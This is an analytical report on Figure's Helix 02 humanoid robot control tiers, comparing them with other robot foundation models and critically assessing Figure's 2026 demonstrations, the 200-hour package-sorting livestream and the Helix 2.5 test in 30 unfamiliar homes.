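"One network" could mean one set of weights for all tasks, one policy (a program that turns observations into actions) for the arms and legs, a system made entirely of learned parts, or joint training of every part. Figure's statements support, at most, the reading that one policy, S1, commands the arms and legs together, and a learned controller, S0, carries out S1's targets.

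### One set of weights for all tasks

Figure explicitly said that the first Helix used a "single set" of weights. The robots used the same weights to handle groceries, operate drawers and hand objects to each other, without extra training for each task. But the set covered two networks, System 2 (S2) and System 1 (S1).

Figure's later claims are weaker. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* says Helix handles dishes, packages and towels with "the same general-purpose architecture". An architecture is the arrangement of a network's layers, so two networks can have the same architecture but entirely different weights.

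Figure says the same Helix 02 network produced both the finger movements and the walking in its dishwasher demonstration. It does not say whether that network picked out a pill or pushed a syringe in other demonstrations, and it uses the plural "neural network policies" for those that use touch and palm cameras. Helix 2.5, from September 2026, had separate checkpoints (saved sets of weights).

Google DeepMind has been more specific about its Gemini Robotics 2 model. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the company used the same checkpoint on the Apollo 2 humanoid with two types of hand and on a pair of Franka arms with a gripper.

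### One policy for the arms and legs

Figure's statements best support this meaning. They list the legs, torso, head, arms, wrists and fingers among S1's outputs. In 2025, Helix could only send the legs a walking velocity, and a separate network determined where each foot went. S1 can now set targets for the left knee and the right thumb in the same pass.

The word "directly" in Figure's description is an overstatement, because S0 can depart from S1's targets to keep the robot upright. S1's targets therefore do not fully determine the movement of any joint that S0 controls.

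### Learned parts throughout

Figure says S0 replaced hand-written code, and it mentions no hand-written controller between the tiers. This mostly supports the claim that Helix 02 consists of learned parts.

The January version of S0 still needed hand-tuned modes on stairs and ramps. Figure describes the system as running "from pixels to torque", but says only that S0 outputs "actuator commands". If those commands are joint positions, a fixed torque formula still runs beneath S0. Figure does not describe its emergency stops or joint limits, which may also be hand-written.

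### Joint training of every part

Figure says it trained S1 and S2 of the first Helix together, but for Helix 02 it says only that S1 still takes latent vectors from S2. It trained S0 entirely in simulation and does not say that errors pass from S0 into S1.

For all three tiers to learn together, the effect of S0's motor commands would have to reach S1's weights. If S1's weights θ₁ produce joint targets q, and S0 turns those into motor commands u, the gradient of the final error L is:

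∂L/∂θ₁ = ∂L/∂u × ∂u/∂q × ∂q/∂θ₁

Software can compute the last two factors because S0 and S1 are both networks. The first is harder because whether a motor command was good depends on how the robot's body moves afterward, and there is no formula for that movement on a physical robot. Reinforcement learning can estimate the effect by trial and error, but S1 would then need simulated camera images and touch readings for every practice robot, neither of which the January version of S0 needed.

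An easier method is to record S1's training demonstrations with S0 already running. If an operator asks for a lean that S0 cannot hold, the attempt fails and the engineers can discard it. The remaining recordings contain targets that S0 could follow, so S1 learns some of S0's limits without any gradient passing through S0. Boston Dynamics and NVIDIA both collect demonstrations through the controller that will later run beneath the policy. Figure has not said whether it does the same.

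Joint training is also not always better. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) describes a humanoid model whose vision-language model (VLM) stayed frozen throughout training. In a simulated test of following instructions, its architecture succeeded in 93.2% of trials, up from 52.8% for the previous architecture. NVIDIA had also switched to a better VLM and changed the layers connecting it to the rest of the model, so freezing may explain only part of the gain.

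In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a compromise in which the action network can use all of the VLM's internal values, but gradients can't flow back from it into the VLM. They instead train the VLM on a separate task, predicting robot actions as tokens, which they consider more stable.

### How other developers divide the work

NVIDIA (2026) uses the same names as Figure for the two parts of GR00T N1.7, an open model with 3 billion parameters. System 2 is a vision-language model that outputs tokens, and System 1 is a diffusion network that combines them with the robot's state to produce continuous actions.

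A whole-body controller, separate from both parts, keeps a humanoid upright. According to NVIDIA's *GR00T-WholeBodyControl*, the N1.5 and N1.6 models used a split controller, with reinforcement learning for the legs and inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put a hand in a given place, for the arms. A workflow that NVIDIA released in May 2026 instead pairs N1.7 with SONIC, its whole-body motion tracker.

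Luo and colleagues had already connected GR00T N1.5 to SONIC. For most tasks, GR00T N1.5 output 78 numbers at a time, with 64 encoding the body's movement and 14 giving the joint angles for the hands. Controlled this way, the robot put a drill in a box and carried the box to a shelf in 7 of 10 trials. Of the systems compared here, this one is most like Helix 02 because it also has a VLM, an action network and a learned whole-body controller.

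Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas has one policy for arms and legs but a very different controller beneath it. Toyota UK's *AI-powered robot developed by Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute* (2025) dates the project's public demonstration to August 2025. Boston Dynamics describes a 450-million-parameter network that sets poses for the hands, feet and torso, along with joint positions for the neck and grippers. It predicts 48 actions at a time, covering 1.6 seconds, and the robot usually carries out 24 before the network runs again.

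The Atlas policy uses the same interface as the robot's teleoperation system, which runs on model predictive control, a method that uses a physics model to calculate the best movements for the next moment and repeats the calculation as the robot moves. Atlas therefore has one policy for the arms and legs, as Helix 02 does, but not all of its parts are learned.

Google DeepMind uses separate models for planning and movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips" and a vision-language model (VLM), ER 2, that plans tasks lasting several minutes. Google DeepMind's model card (2026) lists text as ER 2's only output. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, developers can set up a VLA as a tool for ER 2 to call. ER 2 therefore sends the VLA a readable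 request, whereas S2 in Helix passes S1 a latent vector.

It is less clear what keeps Google DeepMind's humanoids upright. The company's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, on the VLA released in November 2026, says the model balances the robot's center of gravity but does not explain how. In a test on Mercedes-Benz production lines, ER tracked the workflow while the VLA controlled the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, which reported the test in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), noted that the company had not given the number of trials.

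A smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device, has a separate controller beneath it in at least one setup. In *CLIFT* (2026), it runs on a Unitree G1 and outputs joint targets for the arms and hands, but only a walking velocity and a heading for the legs. A controller trained by reinforcement learning uses those two commands to move the legs. Figure divided the work similarly in late 2025.

π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, controls arms on fixed or wheeled bases. It has no legs to balance, and only a simple torque formula runs beneath it. But it does have tiers above. A language policy supplies the next step, such as "open the fridge door", and an image generator produces pictures of how the scene should look soon afterward. The pictures change when the step does, or after four seconds.

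The table compares the part of each system that commands movement.

| System | Output | Rate | What runs beneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 02 (S1) | Joint targets for the whole body | 200 Hz | Learned whole-body controller at 1 kHz |
| GR00T N1.5 with SONIC | Movement code and hand joint angles | Not given for GR00T | Learned whole-body controller at 50 Hz |
| Atlas | Poses for hands, feet and torso; neck and gripper joints | 30 Hz | Model predictive control |
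| Gemini Robotics 2 | Motor control for the whole body | Not given | Not given |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device on a G1 | Arm and hand joint targets, walking velocity, heading | A new chunk every 1.6 s | Learned whole-body controller |
| π0.7 | Joint or gripper targets | 50 Hz (20 Hz on one robot) | Torque formula |

An earlier Physical Intelligence model came closer to being one network for both planning and movement. *π0.5* (2025) describes a single model that first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then outputs one second of joint actions to carry it out. For π0.7, the company moved the writing of these steps to a separate policy with the same architecture.

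### The case for tiers: speed

The simplest argument for tiers is that a robot's computer cannot run a large network a thousand times a second. The table shows how much data the chip would have to read from memory, at two bytes per parameter. Figure has not published the sizes of S1 and S2 for Helix 02, so the table uses those from the first Helix, with S2 running at 8 Hz.

| Network | Parameters | Passes per second | Data read per second |
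|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 7 billion | 8 | 112 GB |
| System 1 | 80 million | 200 | 32 GB |
| System 0 | 10 million | 1,000 | 20 GB |
| One network as large as System 2 | 7 billion | 1,000 | 14,000 GB |

The three tiers need 164 gigabytes a second in total, which is within the 270 that a Jetson Thor can move. The single network would need about 52 times the Thor's limit. If it output chunks of 50 commands, it would need only 280 gigabytes a second, but the robot would follow each chunk for 50 milliseconds without reacting to a stumble.

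*RoboECC* (2026) puts the rate of unoptimized VLAs at 3 to 5 Hz and the rate that real-time control requires at over 30 Hz. Chunks help close that gap, but not if the robot has to stop between them. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports a test in which an industrial arm carried out 25 actions at 20 Hz, then waited for the next chunk. The paper gives the resulting rate as:

rate = actions per chunk / (waiting time + time to carry out the chunk)

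With a wait of 0.11 seconds, this gives 25 / (0.11 + 1.25), or about 18 actions a second; the measured rate was 17.7. With a wait of 3.65 seconds, it gives about 5, and the measured rate was 5.0. Waiting only wastes time for an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid that stopped receiving commands in the middle of a step could fall.

A lower tier lets the robot stay upright during such gaps. The G1 in *CLIFT* carries out a full 1.6-second chunk before its VLA replans. In that time, the 1 cm balance error in the earlier pendulum example would grow to 61 cm, so the lower controller has to correct balance errors on its own.

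Because the fast network does not wait for the slow one, it acts on old information. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes the same dilemma for robots whose large model runs on a remote server. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google similarly put the large part of the model in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot. The delay from image to action was about 250 milliseconds, so at 50 actions a second, each chunk had to contain at least 13 actions to keep the robot moving.

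### The case for tiers: data and retraining

Tiers also let each network learn from data that would be little use to the others. NVIDIA pretrained GR00T N1.7 on 20,854 hours of video that people recorded from their own viewpoint. Increasing the amount of video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion in its dexterity tests. Such video rarely shows the wearer's legs, so it would be little use for training a balance controller. SONIC learned from motion capture, which records the legs precisely but contains no camera images.

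Boston Dynamics gained something similar from its fixed interface. It trained the Atlas policy partly on data from a test stand that consists of only the robot's upper body. The stand's arms match those of Atlas, so the recordings also apply to the full robot.

Developers can also retrain one tier without rebuilding another. Early versions of the Atlas policy could not recover when a part fell on the floor or a bin lid closed. Boston Dynamics added demonstrations of the robot doing so and retrained the policy without changing the algorithms or engineering. SONIC shows the same benefit in a lower tier. Its single tracker followed commands from a gamepad, a VR headset, video, text, music and a VLA without being retrained for each.

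Figure made this argument for the first Helix under the heading "separation of concerns", though it trained that model's two tiers jointly. The argument applies better to S0, which Figure trained separately.

However, tiers are less independent than they look. In its guide to GR00T 1.7, NVIDIA advises developers to choose the whole-body controller before they record any demonstrations, because a different controller would produce different training data for the same movement. Suppose one controller lets a loaded arm sag by 3 cm, and operators learn to aim 3 cm high. A policy trained on their recordings will also aim 3 cm high. If engineers then switch to a controller that lets the arm sag by only 1 cm, the hand will end up 2 cm too high until they retrain the policy. NVIDIA's example task, moving an apple to a plate, used 400 demonstrations.

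Figure faced this problem in spring 2026, when it introduced a version of S0 with camera input. It has not said whether it had to retrain S1.

### The case for tiers: a last line of safety

A lower tier can also block dangerous commands. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) recommends running safety-critical controllers beneath the VLA. Google DeepMind's later card (2026) adds a reasoning model above the VLA to assess whether a task is safe.

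This argument is strongest when engineers can verify the lower tier's limits, such as a maximum joint speed written into the code. S0 is a learned network, so its behavior in unfamiliar situations is harder to guarantee. SONIC is also a learned network, and Luo and colleagues list the lack of a formal treatment of safety among its limitations. Helix 02 may also have hand-written limits, but Figure has not described any.

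### The case against tiers: information lost between them

Each tier passes down only part of the information it has. Joint targets, for example, don't indicate which joints matter most. A robot carrying a full cup and one carrying an empty cup could have identical targets. If the robot with the full cup trips, it should keep that hand level even if its other arm has to swing widely. The January version of S0 receives no images or touch readings that would distinguish the two cups, so its first reaction would follow whatever compromise it learned in training. S1 can change the arm's targets a few milliseconds later, but it cannot signal to S0 in advance that keeping the cup level is a priority.

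A similar loss can happen higher up. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the robot should grasp the handle. Their generated images supply this detail, and they report that the images helped π0.7 follow instructions better and train significantly faster. S2's latent vector could also carry such details, but nobody outside Figure knows whether it does.

Sending more information across a link can require a large additional model. The image generator for π0.7 started from a model with 14 billion parameters, nearly three times the size of π0.7. More detailed information can also go out of date faster. For example, a picture of a hand on a door handle is wrong as soon as the door moves.

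### The case against tiers: targets the lower tier cannot follow

The upper tier can also command movements that the lower tier cannot perform. Luo and colleagues' comparison of movement codes with human body poses, described earlier, shows when this matters most. The table gives the VLA's success rate on each task.

| Task | Movement codes | Body poses |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a carrot | 75% | 60% |
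| Opening a trash can with a foot pedal | 70% | 20% |
| Throwing a can into a pedal-operated trash can | 60% | 0% |

The gap was fairly small for the carrot, which the robot could pick up with both feet on the ground, and much larger when the robot had to stand on one leg. The researchers attribute this to small errors in a predicted pose growing into large tracking failures. A code is more likely to correspond to something the robot can do, because each number in the body code can take only 32 values and SONIC learned the codes together with its movements. Output length does not explain the gap, since the codes had 78 numbers and the poses had 81.

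That training also shows how tiers could be linked more closely. SONIC's reward adjusted both the network that produces the codes and the network that turns them into joint positions. But the VLA learned to output the codes afterward, so even this system did not train every part together.

Developers can also put a filter between the tiers. When a user steers SONIC, software smooths sudden changes, such as a reversal from 6 meters per second forward to 6 backward, before they reach the tracker. Luo and colleagues warn that the robot may still lose balance in very dynamic movements. A filter also adds back some of the hand-written code that learned tiers are supposed to replace.

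### The case against tiers: faults that are hard to trace

When a robot with three control tiers drops a cup, the fault could be in any tier. S2 may have chosen the wrong goal, S1 may have set a bad target, or S0 may have failed to follow a good one.

The link between S1 and S0 is fairly easy to check, because joint targets have a physical meaning. If the hand stops 6 cm short of the cup, engineers can compare the recorded targets with the joints' actual positions. If the targets would have put the hand on the cup, the problem lies in S0, the motors or an unexpected load. If the targets were already 6 cm short, the problem lies in S1 or S2. A single network from cameras to motors would provide no such record, so the tiers make this kind of fault easier to locate.

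Faults are hardest to trace between S2 and S1 because the latent vector S2 sends to S1 has no fixed meaning. If the robot reaches for the wrong cup, engineers cannot tell from the vector whether S2 selected the wrong cup or S1 responded incorrectly to the right selection. They could replace the vector with one from a successful run and check whether the fault disappears, but they would have to run an experiment for each suspected error.

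Models that pass instructions in words avoid this problem. If π0.5 writes "pick up the pillow" when it should pick up a shirt, anyone can identify the mistake. A person can also give the instructions, whereas nobody could coach S1 by writing latent vectors by hand. Ai and colleagues coached π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time. Developers can then train the language policy on the instructions from such sessions so that it learns to give them itself.

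## January to summer 2026: what the Helix 02 demonstrations show

Figure has demonstrated Helix 02 mainly in edited videos of housework, and once in a 200-hour livestream of package sorting. Each video shows that the robot completed a task at least once, but only the livestream gives much idea of how the robot performs over time.

### Four minutes in the kitchen

Figure launched Helix 02 in January with a video of a robot working in a kitchen. The robot walks to a dishwasher, unloads it, carries the dishes across the room and stacks them in cabinets, then reloads the dishwasher and starts it. Figure counts 61 actions in four minutes, without resets or human help. When its hands are full, the robot pushes a drawer shut with its hip and raises the dishwasher door with one foot.

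Most of these actions do not require a single policy that controls both the arms and legs. A conventional manipulation controller can take a plate from a rack while both feet stay on the floor. Carrying the plate across the room is harder, but IHMC's Nadia robot could already move its arms while walking, using steps that people had written out.

The hip and foot movements are better evidence. To close a drawer with the hip, the control system has to specify where the pelvis goes and how far it pushes while the hands keep hold of the dishes. To lift the door, the robot has to shift its weight onto one leg and get the other foot under the door's edge. The velocity commands that Helix sent to the legs in 2025 could not specify either movement.

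Even so, a robot can use its foot as a tool without a single learned policy. A humanoid opened a pedal bin this way in 2023, but it had to stop and switch modes first, whereas Figure describes the kitchen run as one continuous behavior.

Figure also says that the network's movements span four orders of magnitude, from millimeters at the fingers to the length of a room. This slightly overstates the network's range, because System 1 (S1) outputs only the next joint targets, not a whole 10-meter movement, and a long walk repeats similar targets with every stride.

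The Decoder pointed out that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, that the dishes were plastic, and that the robot might do worse in a kitchen with a different layout. Futurism raised the same doubt about a messier kitchen. The doubt was justified because, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), Helix 02 needed training data from the place where it would work.

Viewers can infer very little about the success rate from the video without knowing the number of attempts. If the robot finished the task only once in 20 tries on average, a team that filmed 20 attempts would still have a 64% chance of recording at least one success.

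### How reliable each action has to be

A long task requires very reliable actions. If each action succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the run, the chance of completing 61 in a row is 0.99⁶¹, or about 54%.

Retries change the result a great deal. Suppose the robot can try a failed action once more, but only if the failure has left the scene in a usable state. If r is the share of failures that do, the chance of getting through one action becomes:

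p + (1 − p) × r × p

The table gives the chance of completing all 61 actions.

| Reliability per action | No retries | One retry after half of failures | One retry after every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 3% | 54% |
| 95% | 4% | 20% | 86% |
| 99% | 54% | 73% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Figure lists "implicit error recovery" among the abilities in the video but does not define it. The term probably means that the network corrects mistakes as part of its normal behavior, without a separate recovery program. Figure's 2025 package-sorting model already corrected bad grasps in this way. Error recovery matters because a robot that gets each action right 90% of the time, but can always retry once, succeeds as often as a robot that is 99% reliable and cannot retry.

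Plastic dishes help here too, because a robot may be able to pick up a plastic cup it has dropped, but a broken glass ends the run. Retries also take time. Ten retries of four seconds each would fill a sixth of the kitchen video, so the published run cannot have included many.

The calculation is only a rough guide. It treats failures as independent, but a robot that cannot grip one type of cup will fail with every cup of that type, however often it retries. The result also depends on what Figure counts as an action. If the same four minutes consisted of 30 longer actions, each 99% reliable, the chance of completing them all without retries would be 74%.

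For comparison, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's next model completed 56% of its household trials in unfamiliar homes.

### Four tests of the hands

Figure released four shorter videos alongside the kitchen run to demonstrate the Figure 03's fingertip sensors and palm cameras. The table gives Figure's account of what each sense contributes.

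| Task | Touch | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | Regulates the grip, so that the bottle neither slips nor collapses | No specific role given |
| Taking one pill from an organizer | Guides a precise grasp | The palm camera shows the pill when the head camera cannot |
| Pushing 5 ml from a syringe | Adjusts the force as the plunger's resistance varies | No specific role given |
| Picking metal parts from a cluttered box | Confirms that the grasp is secure | Selects a part that the fingers can reach |

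The metal parts came from Figure's own factory, so this task is the closest to real work. Because the parts overlap and shift whenever the robot touches the pile, a grasp planned from one image may be wrong by the time the fingers arrive.

The syringe task demands the most precision. The plunger in a barrel 15 mm across has to travel 28 mm to push out 5 ml, and each millimeter of error changes the dose by about 0.18 ml. Pressure on the plunger does not indicate how far it has moved, so the robot also needs its cameras or the positions of its finger joints to measure the distance. Figure says the robot dispensed "exactly 5 ml" but gives no measured volumes.

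Figure also says that these policies depend on touch sensing and palm cameras, but it published no trials with either switched off. The pill task is the strongest evidence for this, because the head camera often cannot see the pill. The bottle cap task is weaker evidence, because a person in thick gloves can open a bottle, and a robot with soft fingertips might manage it with a fixed grip.

These four tasks mainly test S1, because System 0 (S0) had no touch or camera input in January and none of the tasks, as Figure describes them, involves walking.

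### March: tidying a living room

In March, Figure had Helix 02 tidy a living room. The robot sprayed a dirty surface and wiped it with a towel, scooped toy blocks from a table into a bin, tossed a pillow onto the couch, and turned a remote control around in its hand to switch off the television.

In several of these actions, the robot uses its body to free its hands. It throws the towel over its shoulder or holds it under an arm, and tucks a container under one arm so that it can pick up toys with both hands. Figure has described touch sensors only in the fingertips, so the robot has to detect a towel slipping from under its arm with its cameras or from small changes in its joints, if it detects this at all.

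The robot also sidesteps between a coffee table and the couch while handling objects, which requires it to place its feet precisely.

Figure says that Helix learned all this "just by adding new data", with no new algorithms or special-case engineering. If so, Figure can add a household task by recording demonstrations and retraining the network, without writing a new controller.

How much work that saves depends on how much data the task needed, which Figure did not publish. At one minute each, the 400 demonstrations in NVIDIA's apple example would take almost seven hours to record, while Calvert's expert programmed the door behavior in under two. Cleaning a living room requires many more skills than either task. Figure also does not say whether the retrained robot could still do the kitchen task. Networks can lose old skills when they learn new ones, and repeating the January run would have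 checked for that. The post does not say how long the cleanup took or how many attempts were made.

### May: two robots make a bed

On 8 May, according to Index.vn, Figure released a video of two robots tidying a bedroom together. They open a door, hang up clothes, put headphones on a stand, close a book, push a chair under a desk, take out trash and make the bed, all in under two minutes.

Other researchers have published success rates for actions similar to two in the Helix 02 video. In the video, one robot drops trash into a bin while holding the pedal down with one foot. Luo and colleagues' robot did much the same in 6 of 10 trials. A robot in the video also pulls a door open while moving out of its way, which IHMC's Alex did in all 12 of its trials. The video is consistent with Helix 02 being as reliable as Alex or less reliable than Luo and colleagues' robot.

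Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* emphasizes the teamwork between the two robots, which exchange no messages and have no shared planner. Each runs the same policy and, according to Figure, infers its partner's intentions from the partner's movements. In the 2025 grocery video, the robots instead coordinated through natural-language commands.

Making the bed is a hard test of coordination because a comforter has no fixed shape, and pulling one side moves the other. But the robots may not need to predict each other's intentions to do it. If both had practiced the same routine many times, each could carry out its own half and adjust to the position of the cloth. Figure does not report stopping one robot partway through, which would help distinguish between these explanations. If the other robot was following its partner, it should wait or change its plan.

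Figure has not stated how often S1 processes new information in Helix 02, but the post also contains a clue. Figure writes that each robot updates its predictions "tens of times per second", and that two minutes "at policy rate" amount to thousands of decisions. Two minutes would contain 24,000 decisions at 200 Hz and 3,600 at 30 Hz, and the lower rate fits both descriptions better. S1 may therefore replan a few dozen times a second and output several joint targets each time, as the first Helix did, although Figure's wording may just be loose.

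### No trials with a tier removed

Neither these videos nor the ladder climb in August shows how much each tier contributes. Figure could measure the effect of S0 by sending S1's targets to a simple torque formula or an older balance controller instead, and counting the falls.

The contribution of System 2 (S2) is harder to judge from a video. S2 is supposed to sequence behaviors, but the kitchen task always needs roughly the same order, which S1 might have learned from its training demonstrations. To test this, Figure could freeze S2's output at the start of the task and let the robot continue. If the robot still unloaded and reloaded the dishwasher, S1 would be keeping track of the task by itself.

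In one comparable experiment, Cui and colleagues found that their robot completed about half as many tasks in a row when they withheld images from its vision-language model. Such a result is more informative about an architecture than a video of a longer or harder task.

### 200 hours of package sorting

On Wednesday 13 May, Figure began a livestream of robots sorting packages at its headquarters in San Jose. heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* traces the idea to the roboticist Scott Walter, who had challenged the company to show what the robot could do. Figure planned an eight-hour shift and kept extending it.

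The work resembled Figure's sorting task of 2025. *I'm Watching a Humanoid Robot Sort Packages* (Pain, 2026) describes a robot taking packages from a chute on its left, turning them label down and pushing them onto a conveyor on its right. Three Figure 03 robots took turns. Each worked for up to four hours, until its battery ran low, then walked to a wireless charger while another took its place. At that rate, 200 hours require about 50 changes of robot.

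The running total at 17 hours comes from Ticong (2026), *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages*; those at 24 and 30 hours from TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*; the one at 72 hours from OODA Loop; and the total for the whole run from heise. All but the heise figure are rounded.

| Hours | Packages | Average time per package |
|---|---|---|
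| 17 | 22,000 | 2.8 s |
| 24 | 28,000 | 3.1 s |
| 30 | 38,000 | 2.8 s |
| 72 | 88,000 | 2.9 s |
| 200 | 249,560 | 2.9 s |

The robots did not slow down over eight days, and they were faster than the Figure 02 had been in June 2025, when the best time was 4.05 seconds. Xataka On's *After Working Alone for an Hour* describes a one-hour session from that earlier work.

In a separate 10-hour contest that heise reports, an intern sorted 12,924 packages and a robot 12,732, a difference of 1.5%. These totals cover all ten hours, so if the intern took an hour of breaks, the intern's pace while working was about 2.5 seconds per package, compared with 2.8 for the robot. The robot's advantage in this job is being able to continue for the other 14 hours of the day.

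### What "zero failures" means

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, repeatedly said that the run had "zero failures", but he cannot have meant that the robots sorted every package correctly. heise mentions a package that fell on the floor and others that a robot placed badly on the belt. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reports a couple of errors in only part of the first shift. The roboticist Ayanna Howard also saw barcodes facing the wrong way, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*.

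There may have been many such errors. About 50 hours into the run, Adcock gave an interview for Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), which reports that Figure aimed to turn 90% of packages the right way for the scanner. That suggests the robots had not yet reached 90%. Even at 90%, they would have turned about 25,000 of the 249,560 packages the wrong way.

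The slower Figure 02 system reached 94.4% accuracy in 2025, although the packages may have been different. At 90% accuracy, the new robots' higher speed would still let them sort about 1,120 packages an hour correctly, compared with about 820 for the fastest version in 2025.

Adcock's claim of "zero failures" is best understood as meaning that the line as a whole never stopped, not that every robot worked perfectly. According to Particle.news, robots detected faults in themselves and walked off for maintenance while others replaced them. Particle.news' *Figure AI Says Helix-02 Humanoids Pass 24-Hour Fully Autonomous Run* adds that the system resets itself if the policy gets stuck. Neither report includes a count of these resets or replacements.

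Still, 200 hours without a stoppage implies, with 95% confidence, that stoppages happen less than once every 67 hours on average, assuming they occur at random and at a constant rate. No comparable estimate is possible for the household tasks.

The run is also the longest public test of Helix 02's balance. S0 issues 720 million sets of motor commands in 200 hours, and Pain saw the robot lean forward for packages that were slightly out of reach. The errors that heise lists do not include a fall. But the robots stayed in one place for most of the run, and the Figure 02 did similar work without S0. The run also required little of S2, because the instruction never changed.

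### Whether people controlled the robots

Some viewers suspected that people were operating the robots remotely. In March, Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes the competing Optimus robot, asked about the living-room video. Benzinga's *Nvidia-Backed Figure Shows Humanoid Robot* (2026) quotes his post, "Autonomously or remotely operated?", and Adcock's answer, "Fully autonomous". Figure had already written in January that its kitchen and dexterity videos were "not teleoperated".

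The question was reasonable given the industry's record. Fortune (2025) reports that people had apparently controlled some of the Optimus robots at a Tesla event, and that Tesla did not advertise this. Benzinga describes a December 2025 video in which an Optimus seemed to take off an invisible headset before it fell over. Remote operators often wear virtual-reality headsets, and a robot that copies an operator's movements would also copy the operator taking the headset off.

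In May, viewers of the package livestream thought a robot was being teleoperated when it raised a hand to its head. Adcock told Bloomberg that there was "absolutely no teleoperation" and that Helix 02 ran entirely on the robots. He said a robot lifts its left hand out of the way every time it turns left for packages. Pain independently noticed the left arm rising and thought the robot was avoiding a metal wall.

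Adcock's explanation is plausible, and anyone could check it against the stream. A movement that recurs at every turn looks more like a learned habit than a person adjusting a headset. Even a real headset gesture would not prove remote control, because Figure trained the first Helix on recordings of teleoperation, and a network trained to imitate operators can also pick up their irrelevant movements.

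The length of the run does not prove that the robots worked autonomously, since remote operators could work in shifts. Figure sells robots, so it has a reason to exaggerate their independence, although TechRadar's reporter thought it had no reason to lie and was not persuaded by the theory that operators wearing headsets controlled them. An outside engineer could test the claim by cutting the robots' wireless connection during a shift and watching whether they kept sorting.

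## September 2026: Helix 2.5 and the test in 30 homes

Figure released its early 2026 videos of housework without success rates. On 17 September 2026, it released a new model, Helix 2.5, with results from 420 trials in 30 homes where its robots had never worked. The robots completed the whole chore in 237 trials, or 56%. Adcock (2026) wrote that day that the "holy grail for robotics" is to generalize, which he described as "doing work in unseen places".

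### From a vision-language model to human video

Helix 02 started from a pretrained VLM and learned to act from robot data that Figure collected where the robot would work. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) explains that a robot that had learned to wash dishes in one kitchen often needed new data to do it in another.

Helix 2.5 started from random weights. Figure pretrained it only on Index, a dataset of human behavior, then fine-tuned it for each chore by training it further on a smaller set of data about that chore. A year earlier, Figure had announced its plan to pretrain on human video as part of Project Go-Big.

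The change could affect how well the robot understands language. The first Helix drew its general knowledge, such as what "the desert item" might mean, from its VLM. Without such a VLM, Helix 2.5 has to learn any language from the captions on Index videos or from its fine-tuning data. The 30-home test did not measure this, because each chore had its own version of the model, so the robot did not need an instruction to tell the chores apart.

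### How Figure collects Index

Index comes from an app through which people upload videos of themselves doing ordinary tasks at home or at work. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that users had uploaded over 16 million videos from 108 countries by the app's public launch, and that Figure had paid them $15 million, or a little under a dollar per video. The app was processing 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that by November the rate had reached 81 minutes a second and the total had grown to 37.5 million videos.

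Every 1,000 hours of Index contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 handled objects and 116 environments. That is an average of less than nine hours per environment, so a network cannot learn much by memorizing one kitchen. Figure processes the videos in five stages:

1. Automatic filters reject videos with poor technical quality, poor image quality or unsuitable content.
2. Analysts check samples from each user for attempts to cheat the filters.
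3. Software converts each video segment into a list of numbers that is similar for similar videos, and discards segments too close to ones Figure already has. If someone films the same sink of dishes every evening, Figure may keep only a few of the recordings.
4. Figure rebalances the remaining videos so that common tasks do not crowd out rare ones.
5. Software adds text captions at several levels of detail.

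Figure does not explain in this post how a network learns robot actions from the videos. Camera movement may have been enough for navigation, but not for folding a towel. The network may learn to connect the videos to robot commands from the fine-tuning data, as WholeBodyVLA did from teleoperation data.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and collected no data in them before the test. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives the rules for each chore.

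| Chore | Requirement for success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both upper corners of the comforter at the head of the bed, with the comforter spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the comforter |

The headline success rates include no partial credit. If the robot folded four towels but left one outside the basket, the trial counted as a failure. A trial also failed if a person had to intervene for safety.

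Before each trial, people scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, put the towels down without arranging them, and messed up the bedding. The robot used the beds, sofas and folding surfaces already in each home, but Figure obtained the toys, towels and bedding separately. An AI model checked that none of these items appeared in the fine-tuning data, and people reviewed its results.

Figure used one fixed checkpoint per chore in all 30 homes, and did not use the test results to choose it. This prevents a common exaggeration, in which a team tests ten checkpoints and reports only the best one, whose score is usually higher than it would be in a second test. According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), the trials were also blind, which usually means that the people running or grading them do not know which model they are testing.

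The robots succeeded at least once in all 30 homes, but the homes may have been easier than typical ones. The writer for 极客公园 thought they looked much like well-lit show apartments.

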